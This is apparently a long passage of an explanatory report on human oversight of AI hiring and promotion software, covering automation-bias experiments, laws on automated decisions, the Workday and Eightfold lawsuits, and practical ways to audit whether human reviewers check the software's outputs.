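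The tendency to favour whichever quality appears as a number should apply most directly to promotions, because Chang and colleagues found it in a promotion decision. A committee that sees "4.2" beside a paragraph about someone's patience with trainees may give the rating too much weight, while the person's manager has more information to draw on.

Wilson's 90% figure is probably not very relevant to a manager who has worked with a candidate for three years. It is more relevant to committee members choosing between similar candidates they don't know, though Wilson's participants worked alone, whereas committee members can hear from people who disagree.

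Hoffman and colleagues found that recruiters who overruled a job test made worse hires. That finding is a poor guide to promotions, because a manager who rejects a "not ready" label may have already seen the employee do most of the new job.

Employers could learn more about their promotion decisions than about their hiring decisions, because employees who are passed over often stay. If many employees labelled "not ready" are promoted a year or two later and do well, the label may have been too harsh, though some of them will have improved in the meantime.

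## Legal tests of whether a person decided

A rejected applicant's rights often depend on whether the law treats the rejection as a person's decision or a machine's. Legislators and courts have set different tests for this, so the same process can count as a person's decision under one test and a machine's under another.

In an invented case, an employer receives 400 applications for a payroll job. Software scores them all, and the recruiter sends the hiring manager the top five names, each with a summary the software wrote. Nobody opens the other 395 CVs, so the software has screened out those applicants. The manager reads the five summaries but not the CVs, invites two people to interview and turns down the other three.

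### Does the output outweigh human judgement?

New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion software whose score, classification or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion, CIO Dive reports. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance.

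The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) gave the quoted phrase a narrow meaning in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law applies only if the employer does one of these things:

- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement

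In the payroll case, the employer relied on the score alone to drop the 395 candidates, so the law applies. It applies even though a manager chose among the rest, because the rule covers early screening.

The position of the three she turned down is less clear. The rule covers tools that make predictions or classifications and excludes those that only transcribe or translate text. A summary doesn't clearly fit either group. One that says a candidate "ran payroll for 300 staff" is probably outside the rule, but adding "strong fit for the role" could trigger the law, because that phrase looks like a recommendation. DCWP published the rule just over four months after ChatGPT's release and gave no example of such a summary.

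The test of weight is also easy to satisfy on paper. Suppose an employer ranks candidates on a match score (30% of the total), experience (35%) and a recruiter's rating (35%), each out of 100. The law doesn't apply because the score has the smallest weight. But a criterion's effect on the ranking also depends on how widely candidates differ on it. If the standard deviations are 15 points for the score, 4 for experience and 2 for the recruiter's rating, multiplying each by its weight gives 4.5, 1.4 and 0.7, so the score largely determines who comes first.

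The research institute Data & Society objected to an earlier draft of the rule on similar grounds. Its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* argued that the city council had meant to cover every tool that substantially assists human judgement, and that DCWP's definition was too narrow.

Where the law does apply, the auditor compares groups by race and sex. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, then divides it by the highest group's share. In one of DCWP's illustrations, which includes only 12 Asian women, 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women score above the median for "culture fit", so the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The employer must publish that ratio but can keep using the tool. A ratio that low might still support a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

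The audit doesn't test whether high scorers do the job well or whether recruiters follow the score. Auditors may also combine data from several employers, and the pymetrics study showed that an overall average can hide unequal treatment in particular jobs.

### Compliance in New York

A team led by Cornell University researchers checked the websites of 391 employers in early 2024 and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used a tool it covers. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and one that decides it is exempt needn't tell anyone.

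DCWP has done little to check those judgements. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's auditors criticised how DCWP handled complaints and found mistakes in its reviews of employers. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, among 32 companies, DCWP had found one case of non-compliance and the auditors found 17 possible ones. Nobody has tested those 17 at a hearing, but the difference suggests that DCWP's count is a poor measure of how many employers comply.

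The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has since promised improvements. But better enforcement wouldn't change the law's definition. An employer could still take its process outside the law, without changing any outcomes, by adding a reviewer whose opinion officially counts for slightly more than the score.

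### Does the decision draw strongly on the score?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

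The 395 applicants have a strong claim that the software alone rejected them. The recruiter could have opened their CVs, but she didn't. The word "solely" seems to rule out a claim by the three whom the manager turned down.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether producing a score can itself count as a decision, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a low score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

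That test captures a score's authority better than "solely" does, because it concerns how much the score influenced the result. The Court set no percentage. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, and it is hard to say how much less often a lender could follow the score and still meet the test. An employer whose managers nearly always agree with its software might also argue that the managers would have made the same choices without it.

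Applying the judgment to the three raises other problems. SCHUFA was a separate company that sold its scores, whereas an employer usually runs recruiting software for its own use, and the vendor processes data on the employer's instructions. The manager also read summaries, while SCHUFA supplied a probability. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly, so a shortlist might well count as one, but the judgment doesn't settle this for hiring.

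European data protection regulators had already addressed token reviewers in their 2018 guidelines. Under those guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

### Could the reviewer have changed the result?

California's privacy regulator has turned a similar idea into a test with three parts. Its regulations took effect in January 2026, and employers already using these tools have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. A human is involved only if the reviewer:

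1. knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
2. analyses the output together with any other information relevant to the decision
3. has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The payroll manager has the authority, but she looked only at the summaries, so she fails the second part of the test. The regulations would treat the software as having replaced her decision-making. If she had read the five CVs and understood how the software chose and summarised them, she would probably have met the test for the three people she turned down, but she still would not have reviewed the other 395 applicants.

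If the reviewer fails the test, the employer must tell applicants about the tool beforehand, explain on request how it used the output, and usually let them opt out. The employer can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. It can also refuse if it uses the tool only to assess someone's ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

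California's test concerns what reviewers are able to do and what they examine, so a reviewer can pass it even when the software determines her choice. Wilson's participants could read the CVs and pick anyone, yet they usually followed even severely biased recommendations. Many of them might have counted as involved under California's test. The "draws strongly" standard would describe their behavior better, but an employer can check whether a manager opened a CV far more easily than it can measure how much a recommendation swayed her.

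Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether there was must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The manager relied only on profiles that software had written, which counts against finding that she was meaningfully involved. The Act also gives employers more freedom to automate than the GDPR does, except where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must tell applicants about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention.

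### Rules that apply even when a person decides

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose. Software intended to filter applications, evaluate candidates or inform promotion decisions is "high-risk", even if a manager makes every decision. An exception covers narrow or preparatory tasks that don't materially influence the outcome, which might include a parser that only rearranges a CV. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so most scoring tools don't qualify.

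Vendors of high-risk systems must design them so that the person overseeing them can interpret, disregard or reverse their output. They must also enable that person to stay aware of automation bias, which few other laws mention by name. Employers must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer could meet the duty on awareness with a warning, but there is little evidence that general warnings change recruiters' choices.

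None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and promotion systems. The GDPR still applies, as does the Act's ban on most software that infers emotions at work, which took effect in February 2025.

Illinois also regulates the effects of AI, regardless of who formally makes the decision. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on recruitment, hiring or promotion, and has required them to tell people that they use it. An older Illinois law on video interviews requires employers to report the race and ethnicity of the applicants they accept and reject, but only if they rely "solely" on AI to choose whom to meet in person. An employer might be able to avoid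 this duty by having one reviewer glance at each result.

Colorado's law is less settled. A 2024 act covered AI that is a "substantial factor" in decisions such as hiring, so a manager's sign-off would not have exempted an employer. Employers would have had to give rejected applicants reasons and an appeal, with human review where feasible. Legislators postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026, then took up a narrower replacement with a planned start in January 2027. Employers hiring in Colorado need to check which version is in force.

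Since October 2025, California's civil rights rules, which are separate from its privacy regulations, have covered software that merely "facilitates" a person's employment decision. Holland & Hart notes that vendors may count as the employer's agents under the same state law.

### Records and explanations

An applicant can seldom show what influenced a decision if the employer has deleted the score. The minimum periods vary widely:

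| Rule | What the employer must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| US federal discrimination rules, private employers | Applications and other hiring and promotion records | One year, or until a discrimination charge is resolved |
| California civil rights rules | Personnel records and data from automated decision systems | Four years |
| New York City Local Law 144 | The published audit summary | Six months after the tool's last use |
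| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Logs that a high-risk system generates automatically | Six months |

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period but requires employers to delete personal data they no longer need. In Illinois, an employer that uses AI to analyse a video interview must delete the recording within 30 days if the applicant asks. An employer that receives such a request during the one-year federal retention period has to work out how to comply with both rules.

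Under the GDPR, someone subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained that phrase in February 2025, in a case where an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a credit score. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of which of her data were used to produce the score and how, and that a formula was not enough. If the company claimed that this would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator would have to weigh that claim against her right to know.

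The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main reasons for that decision. This right probably has little practical use until the rules on high-risk systems apply. Local Law 144 doesn't entitle anyone to an explanation of an individual score.

To give one of the 395 an accurate explanation, the employer would start by telling her that nobody opened her CV. If a language model produced her score, the employer might struggle to add much, because the reasons such a model writes aren't necessarily what determined the score.

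### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, who is Black, is over 40 and has disabilities, sued the HR software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that employers using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). The remaining claims mostly concern disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification, regardless of intent.

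US discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday wasn't Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates. She pointed to a rejection Mobley received late at night, less than an hour after he applied (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024). The timing suggests that no person read his application, though a simple rule about qualifications could reject someone as fast as AI.

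Lin also warned against an "artificial distinction" between human and software decision-makers (quoted in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review*, 2024). But she was deciding only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would amount to a legal claim. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

In May 2025 the judge conditionally certified a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 or over, so that they could learn of the case and join it. Mobley only had to meet a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday had argued that it didn't recommend candidates, but the court said the company's website and its answers to the plaintiffs contradicted this, as People Matters reports. The court's assessment was preliminary, and it did not find that anyone had been denied a job because of a recommendation.

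Three more plaintiffs have since joined Mobley. In March 2026 Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects applicants as well as employees, according to HR Dive. On 22 June she issued a ruling that Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, set out in detail:

- The plaintiffs can sue under California law, even over jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. Its liability would rest on its own conduct, not its customers'.
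- One plaintiff can argue that the software treats signs of illness, such as medical leave, as a substitute for disability.
- Another can't claim discrimination against Asian Americans, because she added the claim without permission.
- The plaintiffs can't argue that Workday is liable for using the tools in its own hiring, which they also added without permission.

ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* describes the June ruling as approving a class action, but Lin had not decided whether to approve one. No court has found that the tools discriminated against anyone.

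Workday denies the claims. A spokesperson said in a statement reported by CNA that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" and that the company tests them rigorously for harm to protected groups. The plaintiffs can't readily check those tests. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that lawyer-client privilege protects the bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers had selected and used it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

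The statement about hiring decisions concerns formal authority. It can be true even if recruiters never open the files that Workday's software ranks low.

In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes alleging discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday used the same screening design across its customers, so one trial could establish whether that design disadvantaged each group. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined.

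Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings, in which the company calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions". Workday says each customer chooses whether to switch on the three disputed features. Two of them compare applications with a job, and the third searches for past applicants. Recruiters and managers then make their own choices, so Workday contends that the court would have to examine each job separately. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000.

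The argument about separate jobs has some merit, because a recommendation's influence varies with the recruiter and the vacancy. That is a reason not to try all the claims together, but the tools could still have determined who got an interview in some cases.

Workday also makes a weaker argument, that the plaintiffs describe in their declarations the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Nearly everyone who joins a lawsuit about rejection has been rejected. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates, by age, of all applicants to each kind of employer, and Workday says the data exchanged in the case doesn't include age.

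Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members could still sue individually, though many would first have to find out whether software had scored them.

### Eightfold's scores as consumer reports

Another lawsuit seeks to give applicants that information. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the recruiting software company Eightfold AI over what they call secret reports on job applicants. Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* relies on a 1970 law best known for regulating credit checks and on California law.

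The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold rates each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5 (Epstein Becker Green) and compiles a dossier to go with the score. According to Akin (2026), they also allege that the company draws on social media profiles, location data and online activity, and attaches labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone at the employer has looked at the application.

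If these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, an employer must get the applicant's permission before obtaining one and give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She can also dispute mistakes, which would help someone whose score was low because a parser had omitted her last job. The law covers information that a reporting agency supplies for use as "a factor" in deciding who is eligible for employment, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Even a manager who read every CV and disagreed with half the scores might therefore have received consumer reports.

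According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold asked the court in April to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software that employers use internally to analyse information applicants have provided. On that view, it is no more a reporting agency than a spreadsheet maker is. That argument would be much weaker if the plaintiffs could prove that Eightfold adds information from other sources. The case is now in federal court, and no ruling on the motion appears to be public.

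## Keeping the evidence and checking the human review

An employer that has to explain a rejection first needs to know how the decision was made. It can start by working backwards through one decision, from the written reason to the interview and the CV. The gaps in that file show which records it should be keeping.

### Tracing one decision backwards

In this invented example, a woman applies to lead a customer support team. The recruiter interviews the 20 applicants with the highest match scores and presents five to the hiring manager. The manager meets two of them and turns the woman down for "not enough leadership experience". The table starts with that reason and traces the decision back one handover at a time.

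| Handover | Wording used | Source evidence | What was lost | Record that would have kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's decision | "Not enough leadership experience" | The recruiter's email | That the recruiter was relying on a summary | The decision, its author and date, and the documents she had opened |
| Recruiter's email | "Great with customers, lighter on leadership" | The interview summary | That the summary covered only formal job titles | The email, with a note that it drew on AI text |
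| Interview summary | "No management roles held" | Transcript: "I ran the night shift for two years, eight people, but on paper I was a senior adviser" | Two years of leading eight people | The transcript, prompt, model version, original output and any edits |
| Match score | "72%", ranked 19th | The parsed fields | That the score treated leadership as missing | The score, cut-off (70%), model version and date |
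| Parsing | "Senior adviser, 2021–2023" | CV: "Senior adviser (acting night-shift lead)" | The words in brackets | The CV as she submitted it, the parsed fields and the parser version |
| Criteria | "Three years in a management role" | Manager to recruiter: "someone who has run a shift" | That running a shift was enough | Notes of the conversation, and each version of the criteria with its author |

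The manager wanted someone who had run a shift, but she turned down a candidate who had run one for two years. The parser and the summary seem to have gone wrong separately. The summary's mistake began with the criteria, because the recruiter followed their wording when asking for "management roles held" in the prompt. A better parser might have raised the candidate's score, but the summary would have stayed the same. Rewording the criteria would have improved the prompt and helped other applicants too.

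The recruiter was in the best position to catch the mistake because she had heard the candidate describe the night shift, but she relied on the summary when she wrote her email three days later.

The trace doesn't show that the manager would otherwise have hired this candidate. Asking the manager now wouldn't settle it, because she knows what happened and may want to defend her choice. The employer could show both versions of the file to a manager from another team without revealing the outcome, but that would still be one person's opinion.

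If the candidate had scored 69%, below the cut-off, the recruiter wouldn't have interviewed her or written about her, and only the last three rows of the table would exist. An employer should also trace the rejection of at least one candidate who scored below the cut-off.

### What to keep

Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend logging four things: the system version behind each screening decision, the settings and cut-offs, the vendor's updates, and any manual overrides. Those logs would cover the score in the example but not the summary or the email. A record that covers the whole path contains:

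- the CV as the candidate submitted it, and the fields the parser produced
- the criteria in force that day, and who wrote them
- the prompt, the product and the model version
- the output before anyone edited it, with the score, rank and cut-off
- each later edit or rewording, with its author
- the documents each reader opened before deciding
- the decision, with its author, time and reasons

Keeping the original output is more important than keeping the means to recreate it, because the employer needs a saved copy to know what the manager read. A language model can produce a different score or summary from the same CV and prompt, and the vendor may no longer have the old version. The prompt and version number are still useful for investigating a mistake.

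*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about using generative models to build, defend and test software, suggests auditing decision records for missing fields. A recruitment team could pull 20 recent files at random and count how many contain all seven items. Emails and edits would probably be missing most often, because that work happens outside the applicant tracking system.

### Rating before seeing the score

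A recruiter who rates a candidate before seeing the AI's score can't anchor on it. Experiments outside hiring suggest that this helps mainly with the first rating.

In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some participants saw each suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used designs meant to make them think first, such as having them answer before they saw the suggestion or making them wait for it. The table gives the share of answers that identified the right ingredient to replace.

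| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Designs that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The slower designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, without lowering overall accuracy. But people using them still accepted 48% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion at once, and they did much worse than people with no AI. The slower designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so committing to an answer may work no better than having to wait.

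Participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions. Those who liked their version of the system also tended to do worse when it was wrong. An employer shouldn't choose a product only because its recruiters enjoy using it.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested more directly whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing the AI's assessment. In their first experiment, 150 people from Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. The AI's assessment of the last case contradicted the statements. In that case, 66% of the people who gave their own verdict before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

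The people who had judged first then saw the AI's assessment and could confirm or change their own. Their accuracy fell to 43%, which wasn't significantly better than the 34% for people who saw the AI first. Of these 74 people, 32 gave the right answer and only 10 accepted the AI's wrong one, which means the other 32 chose "medium". A recruiter might similarly change a clear yes to a maybe.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, produced much the same result. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. After seeing its assessments, 31% of the people who had judged first and 30% of the others were right in all three. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment first improved people's own verdicts in the first experiment but made no clear difference in the second.

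Neither study used recruiters, but together they suggest that an employer should keep the first rating instead of letting the recruiter overwrite it. The score hasn't influenced that rating, which remains useful even if the recruiter later changes her mind. If the rating and the score differ widely, a second person can look at the file. Agudo and colleagues also recommend having a third party examine disagreements between the person and the AI. Surati and colleagues suggest that recruiters also explain their instincts about a candidate before seeing any AI content, but haven't tested this.

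Having reviewers rate every applicant before they see the score would remove most of the time the score saves. At three minutes each, 400 CVs take 20 hours. The employer could instead ask for these ratings only for candidates who reach an interview and a random sample of the others. The files should appear in random order, because a list sorted by score shows reviewers who scored higher.

### Changing what the reader sees

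Hiding the score completely would keep recruiters from anchoring on it or giving it extra weight just because it is a number, but nobody appears to have tested this with match scores. If the score is accurate, hiding it also throws away useful information, and the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment would have done better by following their tool more often. Alternatively, showing the interviewer's rating as a number too should remove the advantage that Chang and colleagues found for a quality when it alone is shown as a number.

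The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) displaying a confidence score with each output. Someone who sees "71%, low confidence" has a reason to open the CV. But an unreliable confidence score can mislead, and a second number gives the reader something else to anchor on.

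Links from each claim in a summary to the transcript speed up checking but do little to reveal omissions. In the traced example, a link from "No management roles held" would have no obvious passage to point to. Software could highlight the parts of the transcript that the summary left out, which would have included the night shift. There seems to be no published evidence on either feature in hiring. An employer that adds links should log how often people click them, since a manager may find a summary more convincing because it has links, even if she never uses them.

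Labelling AI-written text takes little effort, and it stops a manager from mistaking that text for her recruiter's opinion. The label should stay with the text when someone copies it and should name anyone who edited it. The label's effect is uncertain. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux found that recruiters trusted human recommendations more than an AI's, while the Dutch experiments on teachers' contracts provided no evidence that people deferred more to an algorithm than to an expert. If every paragraph in the file carries the same label, readers will probably stop noticing it.

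### Asking for reasons

If an employer asks reviewers for reasons only when they override the software, agreeing with it is easier than disagreeing. Asking for reasons in both cases removes that difference. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to log why reviewers override AI decisions. It also asks them to log what reviewers considered in making their final decisions, which would cover agreement too.

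Writing reasons for 400 decisions would take nearly seven hours at one minute each, and many reviewers would soon be pasting in "does not meet criteria" or asking a chatbot to write them. One fact and its location, such as "CV, page 2: acting night-shift lead", would be quicker to write and easier to check. A reviewer could still copy the fact from an AI summary, so it wouldn't prove that she had read the CV. No experiment with recruiters seems to have tested whether either kind of reason improves decisions.

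### Reading some of the rejected CVs

The safeguards above do little for applicants whose files nobody opens. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes an employer whose software labelled candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager had been trained to review every score, but she concentrated on the greens and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator found that most of the employers it examined thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated they were using them to make solely automated decisions. It cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

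An employer can read a random sample of the rejected CVs to estimate how many good candidates it is losing. EDPS gives 10% as an example sampling rate for decision logs and says that samples should include negative outcomes. A 10% sample of 400 rejected applicants is 40 CVs, which take about two hours to read.

If the reader finds two people who should have had an interview, the best estimate is that the software rejected 20 such people in all, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to almost 70. If the reader finds none, there could still be about 30 among the 400. The employer can combine samples from several similar vacancies to get a better estimate.

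The reader shouldn't know which CVs the software rejected, so the sample needs some accepted ones mixed in. Having two people read the same CVs also helps. If they disagree about who deserves an interview, part of what looks like software error may be a difference of opinion.

Reviewing a sample doesn't make the other 360 rejections human decisions. The ICO expects a person to be meaningfully involved in the decision about each candidate, unless the employer treats the decision as automated and provides the legal safeguards.

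### Testing the reviewers

In another invented example, reviewers look at 400 AI outputs and agree with 380. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether they are doing their job. If the software was wrong 8 times, their 20 overrides could include all 8 mistakes. If it was wrong 40 times, they caught at most half. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore recommends comparing reviewers' override rate with the software's measured error rate.

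The same difficulty affects real systems. RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite figures showing that officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk reoffended. They see this as a sign of too much deference, which may be right, but the 3.2% covers all ratings while the 18% covers only the high ones. If most prisoners receive low ratings that turn out to be correct, officials could have good reason to agree with most ratings.

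A more direct test is to plant mistakes. The employer prepares 100 test files, gives 20 of them a wrong output, and passes all 100 to the reviewers as normal work. The mistakes have to be clear-cut, such as a missing job, another candidate's score, or a summary that changes "helped" to "led". The reviewers catch 6 of the 20.

That is a catch rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%. If an employer planted 200 mistakes and reviewers caught 60, the interval would narrow to about 24% to 37%. But the larger test may not be necessary, because even at a 54% catch rate reviewers would miss nearly half of the mistakes. If the software was wrong 40 times in the original 400 outputs, a 30% catch rate would mean reviewers caught 12 of those mistakes and missed 28. The other 8 of their 20 overrides would have changed correct outputs.

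The test also needs the 80 correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch all 20 mistakes. If the reviewers reject 4 of the 80, or 5%, they are clearly telling good outputs from bad to some extent. If they reject 24, which is also 30%, they would have done as well by rejecting files at random.

The average can also hide differences between reviewers and between types of mistake. One careful reviewer may have made five of the six catches, in which case the confidence interval is too narrow and the 30% doesn't describe any of the reviewers. Or reviewers may catch 5 of 10 missing jobs but only 1 of 10 altered summaries, which would suggest that they open CVs but not transcripts. Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than real ones, so the true catch rate could be lower.

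Both regulators suggest such tests. The EDPS recommends regularly introducing simulated anomalies, where this won't harm anyone, and recording how accurately and quickly people respond. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. An employer can protect applicants by using invented candidates or vacancies it has already filled. It should tell reviewers that tests take place, but not which files are tests.

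Reviewers who catch the software's mistakes can still be influenced by it. To measure that influence, the employer can hide the output for a random 100 of the 400 files and compare how often reviewers' choices match the software's on those files and on the rest. The EDPS similarly recommends periodically testing reviewers without the system's support, which would also show whether they can still do the task unaided.

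Logs of which files people opened are less informative but cost almost nothing to collect. Suppose the reviewers opened these CVs:

| Software's label | Files | CVs opened |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 60 | 57 |
| Amber | 100 | 51 |
| Red | 240 | 12 |
| Total | 400 | 120 |

If all 20 overrides came from files they had opened, the reviewers agreed with 280 outputs without looking at the CV. They opened 30% of all files but only 5% of the red ones. Opening a file doesn't mean reading it, so this log is better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did.

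Time per file has a similar limit, since a long time may only mean that the reviewer left the file open while she was away. A reviewer who gets through 400 files in five hours spends an average of 45 seconds on each. If a competent reviewer needs three minutes per file, she can review only 100 in that time, and the employer can use that figure to set a daily maximum.

Scoring the same CV several times tests the software, but the results also affect how to test reviewers fairly. Identical copies of a CV have received scores out of 10 that differed by more than 1.5 points. If a candidate's scores fall on both sides of the cut-off in five runs, a person should read her CV. Her original score also can't serve in a test of reviewers as a planted mistake or a correct output, because there is no settled answer for the reviewer to find.

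When reviewers catch few of the software's mistakes, fixing the software may help more than training the reviewers. EDPS's checklist includes training on automation bias, but it also warns that a system needing frequent human correction shouldn't be used until its faults are fixed. If the software makes 40 mistakes in 400 and reviewers miss 28, reducing the mistakes to 10 would leave 7 missed at the same catch rate. To match that through training alone, reviewers would have to catch more than 80% of the original 40.

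### When each vendor holds part of the record

To trace how the support candidate was assessed, the employer might need the parser version from one vendor, the prompt and model version behind her score from a second, and the transcript from a third. The email is on the employer's own server. Each company may use a different ID for her and delete her data on a different date.

Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no company would see the whole process even if all of them cooperated. Finding the fault may not be enough to fix it, because the employer is accountable for a discriminatory result but depends on the vendor to change the model, and the vendor can't change the employer's cut-off. A job platform such as LinkedIn or Indeed may hold applicant data that the employer needs for an audit and have no duty to share it.

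Contracts can solve part of this by requiring vendors to disclose how long they keep data and what happens to it when the contract ends. They can also specify who fixes which kind of fault, how quickly and at whose expense. An employer should also ask for notice of updates and a version number on every output. A version number doesn't reveal how a model works, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to refuse. Sharma and Molamohammadi also recommend that employers reassess past candidates when they discover bias, which is possible only if the employer or a vendor still has the original CVs.

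A small employer may have little power to negotiate with the vendor, but it can still save each output as it arrives, with the date and any available version information. It can also keep a fixed set of invented CVs and score them every month. If the scores suddenly shift when the criteria haven't changed, the vendor has probably updated something.

The employer can use the same invented CVs to test the whole chain. One CV could include the line "acting night-shift lead", and the employer would check whether that fact survives parsing, scoring and the recruiter's email. Testing each product separately wouldn't show this.

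### Cost, privacy and hindsight

These checks take staff away from hiring. At three minutes each, reading 40 rejected CVs from a vacancy with 400 applicants takes two hours, and reviewing 100 test files takes another five, plus the time to prepare them. An employer that hires constantly could run the reviewer test twice a year and spread that time over many vacancies. An employer that hires three people a year would learn little from a catch rate, and could more usefully keep the source evidence and trace a single decision.

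Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare this kind of testing with checklists. Tests are expensive, need people who know how to design studies, and may have to be repeated when the software or staff change. Checklists are quick but may not show whether oversight works. An employer could truthfully tick "reviewers know about automation bias" while its reviewers catch only 6 mistakes in 20. The researchers suggest starting with a checklist and testing where it doesn't give a clear answer. This is a sensible way to limit costs, but a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. EDPS (2025) warned that many common assumptions about how people monitor these systems are too optimistic.

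Keeping recordings creates a privacy problem. An interview can include remarks about health, family or a current employer, and a candidate may reasonably want the recording deleted once the job is filled. Keeping only the passages that support the summary would reduce the risk, but nobody could then check what the summary left out. It may be better to keep the full transcript, restrict access to it, and set a deletion date that complies with legal retention periods.

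The employer could also send the candidate the summary soon after the interview and ask her to correct it. The support candidate would have noticed that her night shift was missing. Some candidates would use the chance to improve their answers, so the employer should keep the corrections separate from the original summary. This check, too, seems untested in hiring.

Logging which files reviewers open and how long they spend on them is also a way of monitoring staff. If managers use the logs to rank reviewers, some reviewers will open every CV and leave it on the screen without reading it. Reporting the figures for a whole team makes that less likely, but makes it harder to find a reviewer who isn't reading the CVs.

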